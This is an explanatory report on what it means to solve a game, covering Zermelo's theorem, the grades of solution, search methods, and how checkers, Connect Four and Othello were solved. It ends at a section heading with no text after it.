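# Games that search can solve and games that resist it: from checkers and chess to football

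## What it means to solve a game, and how the size of a game is measured

Solving a game means proving what happens when both sides play perfectly. This is a stricter standard than playing well, because a program that beats every human champion may still lose to a better program, while no opponent can do better against perfect play than the proven result. Researchers have solved checkers, but they have solved chess only for endings with a few pieces left on the board. Nobody knows the result of perfect play from the opening position. For football, it is hard even to say what would have to be proved.

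Most of the theory concerns games in which two players take turns. A position is all the information needed to apply the rules at a given moment, including whose turn it is. A move is one player's turn, so a turn by White and Black's reply are two moves. Chess players count that pair as one move, which this report calls a full move. A game has perfect information if every player sees the whole position at every turn, as in chess, checkers and tic-tac-toe. Poker lacks perfect information, and playing it well requires mixed strategies, in which a player chooses moves at random with fixed probabilities.

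### A game small enough to solve by hand

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap starts with four counters, the game can go in only five ways: 1-1-1-1, 1-1-2, 1-2-1, 2-1-1 or 2-2. The game tree is a branching diagram of these sequences, with the full heap at the top and one line for each legal move. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position, which here is a little under two.

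We can solve this game by working backward from the end. If the heap is empty, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. With one or two counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. Three is a loss, because the player must leave one or two, and the opponent then wins. Four and five are wins, because the player can leave three. Six is a loss, because it leads only to four or five. The pattern continues, so the player to move loses when the number of counters is a multiple of three and wins otherwise.

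This procedure is called backward induction. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and it is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. In games with draws, a position is drawn if no move wins but at least one move draws. The label that the procedure gives the starting position is the game value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly.

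### Zermelo's theorem

The same procedure works for any two-player game with perfect information and no dice, not only games with counters, provided that every game ends. Exactly one of three things is therefore true of chess: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Textbooks call this Zermelo's theorem, after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913.

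*On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2016) extends the result to all such games, with any sets of moves and any numerical payoffs, in a proof of only a few lines. White has a forced win if White has a first move such that, whatever Black replies, White has a second move such that, whatever Black replies, and so on to the end, White finishes ahead. To negate this statement, each "White has a move" becomes "whatever White plays", each "whatever Black replies" becomes "Black has a reply", and the ending becomes "White does not finish ahead". Either the statement or its negation must be true, so either White can force a win or Black can force at least a draw. The same argument with the colours exchanged gives a second pair of alternatives, and the two pairs together leave only the three cases.

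The proof needs the game to be finite. Amir and Evstigneev point out that in chess, a finite number of pieces on a finite number of squares can make only finitely many positions, and they take the game to end in a draw when a position occurs for the third time with the same player to move. Any other fixed limit on repetition would also keep the game finite. The theorem does not provide a way to find out which of the three cases holds, and for chess that question remains open.

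According to *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* by Schwalbe and Walker (1997), who translated Zermelo's paper into English, he cared less about whether a position is won than about how long the win takes. He claimed that a player who can win at all can do so in no more moves than the game has positions, because a longer win would have to repeat a position, and the player could have played the first time as they did the second. He did not use backward induction, although many textbooks credit him with it, and he assumed no rule that stops a game from going on forever.

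Zermelo's argument was also incomplete. Dénes König objected that it in effect assumed Black would reply in the same way each time the position came up. König proved the bound by another method in 1927, and László Kalmár repaired the original idea soon afterwards. Larson (2010), in *Zermelo 1913*, likewise judges the arguments in the 1913 paper incomplete, though the familiar three-way statement follows from its claims. Zermelo ended by noting that the value of the opening position was unknown, and that if anyone settled it exactly, chess "would of course lose the character of a game at all".

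### Four grades of solution

In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) distinguished three grades of solution that researchers had been treating as one. An ultra-weak solution establishes the value of the starting position, such as a win for White, possibly without giving a strategy for achieving it. A weak solution adds a strategy that guarantees this value against any play by the opponent. A strong solution gives the value and a best move for every position that legal play can reach.

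Allis required that the strategy in a weak or strong solution run on reasonable resources, by which he meant roughly a current computer and a few minutes per move. Without such a condition, chess would already count as solved, because searching the whole tree is a valid strategy given unlimited time. He also proposed calling a game "solved", without a qualifier, only when it is at least weakly solved.

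A weak solution can look feeble in play. Tic-tac-toe is a draw, so a weak solution of it only has to guarantee a draw, and it is still correct if the player following it misses a win after the opponent blunders. In a game that the first player wins, a weak solution may not help the second player at all. A player with a strong solution can punish every mistake, but the solution also has to cover enormous numbers of positions that arise only if both players blunder.

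*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2026) defines a grade between weakly and strongly solved. It concerns the positions that can arise when one player, the careful one, makes a best move at every turn and the opponent plays any legal moves, however bad. A fixed rule decides among equally good moves, and the set includes the positions that arise with either player in the careful role. A semi-strong solution gives the exact value of every position in this set, and a best move wherever the careful player is to move. With it, a computer opponent can play without error and take advantage of every mistake. The guarantee depends on the tie-breaking rule, because a careful player who departs from it, even for an equally good move, can reach positions outside the set.

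### How a search can skip part of the tree

The computation needed for each of these grades of solution depends on how much of the tree a program can leave out. The standard method is alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot change the result. A tree with eight end points shows how this works. Suppose the first player chooses move A, B or C, the second player replies, and the game ends. The numbers are points for the first player, so the second player wants them low.

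| First player's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Result if the second player replies best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | none | 4 |

The program works through the table from left to right and from top to bottom. The first three end points show that A is worth 3. The first reply to B gives a 2, so the program can skip the 7 and the 8 and go on to C. The second player can already hold B to 2, and further replies would only give that player more to choose from, so B is worth at most 2 whatever the skipped numbers are. The first player can already get 3 from A. Move C turns out to be worth 4, which is the value of the game, and the program has examined six end points instead of eight.

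The order of search matters a good deal. If the program had begun with C and looked at the second player's best reply first each time, it would have needed only four end points, namely both under C, the one worth 3 under A and the one worth 2 under B. In larger trees the same test applies at both players' turns. "Alpha" is the result that the player to move is already sure of, and "beta" is the limit that the opponent can already enforce. Once alpha reaches beta, the rest of the branch cannot affect the result.

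If every position has b legal moves and every game lasts d moves, the full tree has about b^d end points, but an alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering visits only on the order of b^(d/2) positions, the square root of that number. To prove that the first player can get at least a certain result, the search has to find only one good move at each of the first player's turns, though it must deal with every reply by the opponent, so only half the levels of the tree branch. Proving that the first player can get no more than that takes the same kind of search with the roles exchanged.

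### What each grade costs

Takizawa compares the grades on an idealised tree of this kind, with the same number of legal moves in every position, no repeated positions, and perfect move ordering. The last column gives the figures for ten legal moves per position and games of twenty moves.

| Grade | What the solver knows | Positions to visit, roughly | b = 10, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | Value of the starting position | No general figure | None |
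| Weak | That value, and a strategy that guarantees it | b^(d/2) | 10^10 |
| Semi-strong | Exact values and best moves wherever an opponent can steer a player who never errs | d·b^(d/2) | 2 × 10^11 |
| Strong | Value and a best move for every reachable position | b^d | 10^20 |

A computer that examined a hundred million positions a second would finish the weak solution in under two minutes and the semi-strong one in just over half an hour. The strong solution would take about 32,000 years.

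The extra factor of d comes from checking alternatives. A weak solution needs only a move that is good enough. A semi-strong solution also requires proof that no other move is better at each of the careful player's turns, and each check is a separate search. As the game progresses, the positions to check become more numerous and the searches get shorter, so each of the d levels takes roughly b^(d/2) work.

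These figures are orders of magnitude and leave out constant factors. They make search look more efficient than it is because they assume the program tries the best move first, and a program that already knew the best move would hardly need to search. They also assume that no position occurs twice, but positions do recur in real games, which helps the solver.

### Two ways to measure size

Allis distinguished two measures of the size of a game. State-space complexity is the number of legal positions reachable from the start. Game-tree complexity is the number of end points in the smallest search tree that includes every move at each level and determines the result of perfect play from the starting position.

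In tic-tac-toe, the number of possible arrangements of the board is far larger than the number of legal positions. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. In real play the number of crosses equals the number of noughts or exceeds it by one, which reduces the count to 6,046. Removing arrangements that could arise only if play continued after a win leaves 5,478 legal positions. Larger games have too many arrangements to check them all, so Allis suggested drawing a random sample and estimating what fraction is legal. He tested this on tic-tac-toe with ten samples of a thousand arrangements each. The estimates ranged from 4,920 to 5,983 and averaged 5,479, one more than the true number.

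The game tree of tic-tac-toe is much larger. There are nine first moves, eight replies, seven moves after that and so on, for at most 9! = 362,880 sequences. Some games end early with three in a row, so the exact number of possible games is 255,168. This is also the game-tree complexity, because tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play and a draw is certain only when the board is full, which means the tree has to run to the ninth move. For bigger games, the usual estimate raises the average branching factor to the power of the average game length. Claude Shannon estimated the size of the chess tree this way.

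The tree is larger than the set of positions because different orders of play can lead to the same position. Cross in the corner, nought in the centre, cross on an edge gives the same board as playing the two crosses in the opposite order, but the tree contains that board, and everything below it, twice. Similarly, there are 10,946 ways to play out a heap of twenty counters, but those games contain only 40 different positions, even counting the same heap as two positions when either player could be on turn.

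A program that stores the value of each position it has searched can look the value up the next time instead of searching again. The full tic-tac-toe tree has 549,946 nodes, the points where its branches meet or end. If the program turns back whenever it reaches a position it has already searched, it makes 16,168 visits. If it also treats rotations and reflections of the board as the same position, it makes 2,271 visits and stores 765 positions.

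The short cut is safe because the value of a position depends on what can happen next, not on how the players got there. The definition of a position therefore has to be strict. Two chessboards can look identical and still be different positions if White may castle in one but has lost the right in the other, or if one is closer to a draw by repetition. Storing positions uses memory, which in large games often runs out before time does. In 1994 Allis put the practical limit for solving a game by listing all its positions at about 10^11 positions.

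### Connect Four, at four and a half trillion positions

Connect Four lies somewhat beyond that limit. Two players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column, and the first player to line up four discs wins. The game has 4,531,985,219,092 positions. Estimates of its game-tree complexity are around 10^21, more than a hundred million times the number of positions.

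Connect Four was one of the earlier well-known games to be solved. James Allen solved it in 1988 by describing winning strategies, and Victor Allis, working independently, published a solution fifteen days later that also relied more on knowledge of the game than on raw search. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column. In 1995 John Tromp built a database with the value of every position after eight moves. Programs could solve any deeper position in seconds, so the database was in practice a strong solution, but researchers generally thought a table covering every position was out of reach.

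Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, built one with a program that handles positions in sets rather than one at a time. The program describes each position by 50 yes-or-no values: seven for each column, which record how high the discs reach and whose they are, and one for whose turn it is. It stores a whole set of positions as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that checks these values in a fixed order and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Wherever two parts of the chart would be identical, the diagram keeps only one copy. Connect Four positions have so much structure in common that a single diagram with 59,853,336 nodes describes all four and a half trillion of them, about 75,000 per node.

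The program made two passes. The first started from the empty board and computed the set of all positions with one disc, then with two, and so on up to the full board. The second worked back from the full board, splitting each set into won, drawn and lost positions. It used the same rules that settle the heap of counters, but applied them to billions of positions in one operation. Working backward from finished games in this way is called retrograde analysis, and much of the solution of checkers also relied on it.

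The computation took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of main memory. The finished table fills 89.6 GB, or about a sixth of a bit per position. It is this small partly because it omits drawn positions, which can be inferred because they are neither won nor lost. An earlier group, using a hybrid method, had estimated that the computation would take 93 days on a machine with 192 GB. Much of Böck's improvement came from the 50-value description. With the more obvious description, which uses two values per cell, the same computer ran out of memory.

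Of the seven opening moves, one wins for the first player, two draw and four lose. The table records who wins but not how fast, so Böck added an alpha-beta search that uses it. The search confirmed that the first player, starting in the centre, wins on the 41st move, one short of a full board. It took 9.2 seconds with the table and 128 seconds without it. Slightly larger boards are still hard to solve. One more row multiplies the number of positions by about 36, and just counting them took Böck's program almost two days.

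Connect Four also shows how the grades of solution compare in size. Takizawa ran an alpha-beta search that used an existing strong solution to try the best moves first. A weak solution then required 96 million positions and a semi-strong one 499 million, about five times as many. The strong solution is about 9,000 times larger than the semi-strong one. For the first move, the weak search covers only the centre opening, while the semi-strong search has to cover all seven openings because the player who errs may be the one who starts. These numbers measure how large a proof has to be when the answers are already known, and exclude the work of finding them, which is most of the work in a new game.

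### Why size is not everything

Connect Four yielded to better bookkeeping. Other games are far larger and need no search at all, because somebody noticed something about their structure.

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published a complete theory of the game at the start of the twentieth century. A player can tell who will win by writing the heap sizes in binary, one under the other, and counting the ones in each column. With best play, the player to move loses if every column has an even number of ones and wins otherwise. For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by cutting the heap of 3 down to 1. The heaps are then 001, 100 and 101, and every column has an even number of ones.

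The reason is again backward induction, applied to all positions at once. The empty table, where the player to move has already lost, has only even columns. Any move from an all-even position changes exactly one heap, so it must leave some column odd. From a position with an odd column, the player can always make every column even by choosing a heap with a one in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns. The leftmost flipped digit changes from one to zero, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. Three heaps of up to a million counters allow about 10^18 arrangements, hundreds of thousands of times as many as Connect Four has positions, but a player with pencil and paper can work out any of them by looking at twenty columns.

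In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect one pair of opposite sides. When the board is full, exactly one player has made a connection, so there are no draws. John Nash showed in 1949 that the first player must have a winning strategy, using an argument now known as strategy stealing. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, pretend it was not there, and follow that strategy. If the strategy ever called for the cell holding the extra stone, the first player could place another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so the first player would win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no winning strategy, and since draws are impossible, by Zermelo's theorem the first player must have one.

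The argument holds on a board of any size, including boards with more positions than any computer could list, but it doesn't show where to play. Allis therefore used Hex as his example of an ultra-weak solution, and remarked that the solution was of little use to players. Researchers have since used search to find explicit winning strategies, but only for small boards.

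## Checkers: a proof built from both ends of the game

Checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Leading players had suspected this for decades before *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced a proof. Jonathan Schaeffer had begun work on the problem at the University of Alberta in 1989. The proof also provides a strategy that secures at least a draw with either colour against any opponent, which makes it a weak solution.

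Each player starts with twelve pieces, called men, on an 8 × 8 board. Men move one square diagonally forward. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backward. Players capture an enemy piece by jumping over it, and they must capture when they can. A player with no pieces or no legal move loses. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, roughly a hundred million times as many as Connect Four. This count includes some positions that cannot arise in play, such as twelve kings against twelve.

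Schaeffer first aimed to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley. His team's program, Chinook, lost a match to Tinsley in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died a few months later, so it remained unclear who was better. A program with a proven strategy could not lose to anyone, but the first attempt at a proof failed. The team put the project on hold from 1997 to 2001 (University of Alberta, *Project Milestones*). Schaeffer (2007) called the 1989 start naïve, given the size of the game and the computers of the time.

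The successful attempt to solve checkers worked from both ends of the game. One set of programs started from finished games and worked backward, computing the exact value of every position with ten pieces or fewer. Another set searched forward from the opening until it reached those positions.

### Working backward from finished games

The backward half used retrograde analysis, the method that later produced the complete table for Connect Four. Checkers needs one extra step because kings can move back and forth, returning the game to an earlier position. *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations*, by Lake, Schaeffer and Lu, describes the procedure. The program first marks every position as unknown, then marks finished positions as lost for the player to move. It then goes through the unknown positions repeatedly, marking each one as won or lost as soon as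 backward induction determines the result. When a complete pass changes nothing, the remaining unknown positions are draws.

Here is a made-up game with six positions, in which E and F form a loop.

| Position | Player to move | Legal moves | Result for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | None | Lost (finished game) |
| B | Black | To A | Won (first pass) |
| C | White | To B | Lost (second pass) |
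| D | Black | To C or E | Won (third pass) |
| E | White | To B or F | Draw |
| F | Black | To E | Draw |

On the first pass the program can mark only B, because Black can move from there to A. On the second it marks C, where White must move to B. It cannot yet mark E, because White could also move to F, which is still unmarked. On the third pass it marks D as won because Black can move to C, whatever the value of E. The fourth pass changes nothing, so E and F are draws. White avoids B by moving to F, Black has to move back to E, and the game never ends.

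The same reasoning works for any number of positions. A position that is still unknown at the end has no move to a lost position, or the program would have marked it as won. It also has at least one move to another unknown position, or the program would have marked it as lost. Each player can therefore keep the game among the unknown positions indefinitely, so neither can force a win.

### Thirty-nine trillion positions

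Captured pieces never return to the board, so the program could solve all positions with one piece, then two, and so on, looking up the result of each capture in a table it had already completed. Men never move backward and kings never turn back into men, which allowed the team to divide the work further. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues split the positions with five pieces on each side into 630 slices, the largest of which took 2.3 days on a 64-processor machine (*Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, 2004). Because captures are compulsory, the program could settle more than 60% of a typical slice immediately, but the rest could take a hundred passes or more. Once few positions were changing, the program stopped rereading the whole slice and checked only positions one move before those it had just settled.

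The team took until the mid-1990s to finish computing the eight-piece positions. In 2001 the same computation took a month. The ten-piece database, finished in 2005, covers 39,271,258,813,439 positions, nearly 400 times the number that Allis had considered practical in 1994. It fits into 237 gigabytes, at more than 150 positions per byte. To save space, the team stored only whether a position is won, lost or drawn, and left out the roughly three-quarters of positions in which one side could capture or was threatening to. A program can work out the result of an omitted position by playing a few moves and looking up the position it reaches.

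### Searching for the cheapest proof

For the forward half, the team used proof-number search to choose which of the enormous number of unsettled positions to examine next. *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers*, by Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues, traces the method to work by Allis. The search answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether Black can force a win. For that question, a position's proof number is the smallest number of unexamined positions below it that would have to be wins for Black to make the answer yes. An unexamined position counts as 1, a proven win for Black as 0, and a position proven not to be a win for Black as infinity.

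When Black is to move, one good move is enough, so the position takes the smallest proof number among its moves. When White is to move, Black needs an answer to every move, so the program adds up the moves' proof numbers. A second number, the disproof number, measures how much work it would take to show that the answer is no. The program calculates it with the two rules swapped.

Suppose Black can choose between moves X and Y. White has three replies to X, all unexamined, so X has a proof number of 3. White has two replies to Y, but the program has already proved that one of them loses, so Y has a proof number of 1. The program therefore examines the other reply to Y. If Black has only one move after that reply, and White can answer it in five ways, the proof number of Y rises to 5 and the program switches to X.

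An ordinary alpha-beta search looks about equally far ahead along every line. Proof-number search can follow a line very deep if there are few alternatives to rule out, and checkers has many such lines because a player who must capture usually has only one way to do it. Proving a draw takes two proofs, one that Black cannot force a win and one that White cannot.

In the checkers project, a program called the manager stored the proof tree and sent several hundred positions at a time to other computers. For each position, Chinook first ran an alpha-beta search, usually for about 15 seconds and to a depth of 17 to 23 moves. If this proved nothing, a version of proof-number search that needs less memory ran for 100 seconds. The search could stop along any line that reached ten pieces, because the database held the exact result. This saved a great deal of searching, since demonstrating the win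 from one ten-piece position takes 279 moves.

The manager also postponed the tedious parts of the proof. A player who is hopelessly behind can still give away pieces to delay reaching the database, and a proof has to cover all of those moves. In *Solving Checkers*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues describe how the manager at first relied on Chinook's evaluation function, which estimates who stands better without searching to the end of the game. With a man worth 100 points, it built a provisional proof by treating any advantage above 125 as a win. It then raised the threshold step by step until the proof no longer depended on these estimates. For the first opening solved, known as the White Doctor, the provisional proof took a month. Raising the threshold and checking for bugs took another eight months.

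### Why so few positions were enough

Black moves first in checkers and has seven possible opening moves. To prove that the game is a draw, the team had to find one that is safe against every reply, and a reply to each of the other six that gets White at least a draw. The safe move is 9-13, in the numbering of squares that players use. The team proved that Black gets at least a draw against all seven of White's replies to it, and that one of those replies also guarantees White a draw.

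Against five of the other opening moves, White can offer a piece that Black is obliged to take, which leaves a single position to analyse. White could do the same against the sixth, but human experts thought that this would lose, so the team chose a different reply and proved all seven of Black's continuations. The whole proof therefore rests on 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move sequences, and the White Doctor is not among the 19.

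The forward search took about 10^14 calculations, or ten million searches of ten million positions each. An average of 50 computers worked on it continuously in the final year, though the project had used the most processors, more than 200, in 1992. The database and the forward search together cover fewer than one in three million of the game's 500 billion billion positions, even when repeated visits are counted as different positions. *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), a news story, wrongly described the team as sifting through all 500 billion billion.

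Much of the saving is common to weak solutions in general, and the rest comes from the way checkers is played. Positions with 20 or more pieces make up 93% of the total, but most of them include kings, and men rarely reach the far side to become kings until many pieces have been captured. Of about 9 × 10^19 positions with all 24 pieces, Schaeffer's team counted fewer than 10^12 as plausible. After also excluding lopsided positions, the team estimated that the whole game has about 1.5 × 10^14 plausible positions. This was a rough guide to the work ahead, since a proof also has to refute some implausible play.

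Neither a database nor a search would have been practical alone. According to *Checkers Is Solved*, a database of the whole game might take 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression. An alpha-beta search without a database would have to visit about 10^21 positions, even assuming perfect move ordering, only eight choices whenever there is no capture, and games of 70 moves. A database suits the end of the game, where there are few pieces and so relatively few positions to list, but wins can take hundreds of moves to play out. Search suits the start, where there are too many positions to list, but compulsory captures soon bring the game down towards ten pieces.

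### What the solution leaves out

Like other weak solutions, the proof does not necessarily show how to beat an opponent who makes a losing mistake. Once ten pieces are left, the database shows which moves keep a win but not how long the win will take, so in principle a program could move from one winning position to another without getting closer to winning. The team had not seen this happen in practice.

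The team stored only the top of the strategy's proof tree, about ten million positions, because the complete tree would have filled many tens of terabytes. When a user follows a line beyond the stored part, the program repeats the search from there. This takes about two minutes, which is within the few minutes per move that Allis allowed for a solution.

The proof also does not cover everything that tournament players care about. They find the normal starting position dull, so they draw the first three moves at random from 174 possible openings. The team needed 19 of these for the proof, and their values do not determine the values of all the others. Ed Gilbert, an engineer who wrote a rival checkers program, told The Checker Maven a month before the announcement that he expected the solution to have very little effect on human play (*10-Piece Endgame Database Now Available*).

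### Guarding against errors

A mistake early in the database could have spread to everything built on it. During the computation, the team dealt with a faulty processor, bad memory and a disk crash. At least once a month, a file changed while being copied over the network. The programs attached a checksum, a short number computed from the data, to every block of 1,024 bytes, and checked the data against it each time they read the block. They also rechecked each finished slice to make sure every result agreed with the results one move later. This took about 40% of the computing time.

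Even so, wrong results can agree with each other. In the six-position game above, suppose a faulty program marked E as lost and F as won. Both marks would pass the test, because Black can move from F to a position marked as lost for White, and White can move from E only to positions marked as won for Black. But Black never wins, because play goes back and forth. Lake and colleagues acknowledged that their check could miss isolated loops, though they considered an error extremely unlikely. In 2001 Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice independently computed the positions with up to eight pieces, and a comparison with their results revealed a few thousand errors in Chinook's seven-piece database, which had passed every test.

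Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the best check is for someone else to repeat the work. Gilbert did this for much of the database. He used four home computers for nearly a year to compute all positions with up to five pieces on each side, and by 2005 he had confirmed the team's nine-piece results and 30% of the ten-piece ones.

Repetition also caused trouble in the forward search. Whether a position is about to be drawn by repetition depends on how the players reached it, so a program that stores "draw" and reuses it after a different sequence of moves may be wrong. The manager therefore never saved a result that depended unsafely on a repetition. The team found other errors only on inspection. In August 2004 it believed it had finished the White Doctor, then found that the program had skipped some positions in which one side was seven or more men ahead. Filling the gap took until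 January 2005. The team compared the finished proof with 428 positions from a standard book on the opening and found no disagreement, although for some of them the proof gave only a limit on the result, or no information.

*Checkers Is Solved* also argues that a wrong value 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not affect the final answer, because it would have to change the result at every level back to the starting position. This argument is more reassuring about stray hardware faults than about a bug that affects many positions in the same way, as the one in the White Doctor proof did. The team put the proof online and invited players to look for flaws. The project's website, the University of Alberta's *World Man-Machine Checkers Champion*, now lists both the proof and the database queries as disabled.

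## Othello: a proof that searched a tiny share of the positions

Othello on the standard 8 × 8 board is also a draw. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved this with another weak solution, sixteen years after the checkers result. The checkers team could stop searching a line once it reached their endgame database. Othello had no such database, so the search had to run to the end of the game. The search stayed manageable because a strong Othello program first predicted which positions were worth solving.

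The game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of the board, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The player then flips all the trapped discs. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

Every move fills a square for good, so a game has at most 60 moves, not counting passes, and no position can occur twice. A proof for Othello therefore avoids the problems with repetition that complicated the checkers proof. But because discs never leave the board, an endgame database would be enormous. With ten squares still empty, there are more than 10^27 ways to choose the empty squares and colour the discs, although many of these cannot arise in play. The ten-piece checkers database has about 4 × 10^13 positions. Each of these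 late Othello positions is easy to search, however, because the players can fill ten squares in at most 3.6 million orders.

### How predictions shrink a proof

Suppose Black has three possible moves and White has ten replies to each, which makes 30 positions. To show that Black cannot win, a program has to answer each move with one reply that gets White at least a draw. If it tries a good reply first each time, it can solve three positions and ignore the other 27, but otherwise it may solve many losing replies before it finds a good one.

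An evaluation function can guide the choice by predicting the value of all 30 positions. The program then takes the most promising reply to each of Black's moves and solves only those three positions exactly. If the exact search shows that a prediction was wrong, the program tries another reply. A wrong prediction adds work but doesn't weaken the proof, because every value in the finished proof comes from an exact search.

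### From three million positions to a billion and a half

Takizawa used predictions in this way at two points, ten and twenty-four moves into the game. Both the predictions and the exact searches came from Edax, a strong Othello program by Richard Delorme that uses alpha-beta search.

After ten moves, 50 squares are empty. There are 2,958,551 such positions in which the player to move has a legal move, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. Edax evaluated each of them for ten seconds on one processor core, which adds up to nearly a year of processor time, and spent longer on those that looked close to a draw.

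Another program then searched the first ten moves, using these predictions as the values at the end of each line. It followed only the best move where the predictions implied that the player to move was winning, and all legal moves everywhere else. When several moves had equal predicted values, it preferred positions that were common in a collection of 61,549 games from the French Othello Federation. This left 2,587 positions. If the predictions for these were right, the opening position would be a draw by backward induction, whatever the values of the nearly three million others.

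The next step was to prove the 2,587 predictions, but a position with 50 empty squares was too large for Edax to solve directly. In *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an article for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, Yamana (山名, 2024) infers that the limits of existing programs determined where to divide the game. These programs can predict results very accurately after the first ten moves, and they can search the last 36 moves to the end, though slowly. Quick predictions are less accurate during the fourteen moves in between.

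For these middle moves, Takizawa's program used Edax's evaluation function with little or no search. The program accepted the function's estimate if it put one side more than ten discs ahead, and otherwise looked two moves further. From these rough predictions, it listed positions with 36 empty squares whose values would together settle a position with 50. Edax then solved these positions. If any results contradicted the predictions, the program stored the correct values and made a new list of positions still to solve, repeating this until none were left.

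The proof required exact searches of 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares, an average of about 580,000 for each of the 2,587 predictions. All the predictions were correct.

Edax could search within a narrow range of scores instead of finding the exact final score of each position. Any squares still empty at the end count for the winner, so the two scores add up to 64 and differ by an even number, which makes two discs the smallest possible winning margin. At first, Takizawa had Edax compute exact scores only between −3 and +3, so that the results would still be usable if the game was a two-disc win for White. Later searches of closer positions used a range of −1 to +1, which is enough to tell a win from a draw or a loss.

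### One position in seven billion

In total, Edax visited about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or a billion for each position it solved. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz core would have taken roughly 1,300 years. The work ran on supercomputers at Takizawa's employer, Preferred Networks, a Japanese company that lets staff spend a fifth of their time on their own projects.

Othello has roughly 10^28 positions, about twenty million times as many as checkers. The search covered around one in seven billion of Othello's positions, even if every repeat visit counts as a new position. In checkers, the database and the search together covered up to one in three million.

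The total is also far below what the square-root rule for alpha-beta search suggests. With about ten legal moves per position and 58 moves per game, the tree has 10^58 end points, and perfect move ordering would still leave about 10^29 positions to visit. The rule counts a position again each time a different move order reaches it. It also assumes that the opponent always has ten replies, whereas a program looking for a short proof can prefer moves that leave the opponent fewer. Takizawa credits the design of the search for the low total, but did not measure how much each of these factors contributed.

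### Why clearly lost positions still need a proof

Much of this effort went into searches in which one side already looked clearly ahead. Takizawa found this by sorting the visited positions by predicted score.

A post on Econlib had proposed solving Othello by cutting off each line as soon as one player was clearly losing. This would probably give the right answer, but it would not be a proof, because "clearly losing" is itself a prediction. Suppose the search rejects a Black move because White has a reply that seems to put Black 30 discs behind. If Black can in fact win from there, that reply doesn't show the move is bad. White may have another reply that does, but the proof has a gap until someone checks. The checkers team had used a similar cut-off, but only for its provisional proof.

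Large predicted leads were not always reliable, and Edax took a long time to solve some of the positions that had them. Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation function makes systematic errors in positions that rarely arise in real games. Othello programmers commonly tune such functions on games between strong players.

Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, gives the same difficulty as one reason neural networks have helped much more with playing games than with solving them. A program that only needs to play well can search a narrow tree of good moves for both sides. A solver cannot ignore any move by the losing side, so it has to deal with huge numbers of extremely unlikely positions, and evaluating each one with a neural network is slow.

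### Could a change to Edax have left a gap?

Since every exact result came from Edax, an error in its search could undermine the proof. Before Edax searches a position to the end, it runs shallower searches to find out which moves to try first. *Othello is Solved* reports that Takizawa changed the program to disable "aspiration search" during this stage. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a forum thread that ernest started in 2023, John Kominek took this as an attempt to switch off shortcuts that would invalidate a proof, and doubted that it ruled out every possible oversight.

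Delorme, who wrote Edax, replied that aspiration search narrows the range of scores considered, as in the searches between −3 and +3, and is not a shortcut of that kind. Edax can skip moves that look unpromising, but it turns this off when solving a position. Delorme then read the modified code and approved it. The shallow searches now used the full range from −64 to +64, while the final search kept its previous range. A poor shallow search can slow the final one but cannot change its result.

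This answers Kominek's objection, but the change may not have helped much. In Delorme's test on 37 positions, the modified program visited only about 0.5% fewer positions than the original.

Delorme had also tested Edax's endgame solver on thousands of positions from real games. To guard against hardware faults, Takizawa ran the vast majority of the calculations on machines with error-correcting memory. Searches with a predicted margin of 30 or more used a single core, so anyone who repeats one should visit exactly the same number of positions. Takizawa published the code and results, and argued that a stray error would be very unlikely to change the final value. A systematic bug remains possible, as it does for checkers.

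### Playing from the proof

The proof comes with a program that never loses from the opening position. While more than 36 squares are empty, the program looks up its moves in the table of results, and then it uses Edax. If both sides play the moves it chooses, they fill the board and finish with 32 discs each.

Takizawa acknowledged that the result barely qualifies as a weak solution, because Edax needs a lot of computation for some positions with 36 empty squares. A larger table would reduce the waiting time, but Takizawa announced the result without computing one.

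Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023), whose writer had co-written an Othello program in the 1980s, describes the draw as a surprising coincidence, because so many final scores are possible and moving first matters so much. But Othello players had long been almost certain that the game was a draw, according to Yamana, who expected little change in how they play because nobody could memorise all the best moves.

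### Punishing every mistake on a smaller board

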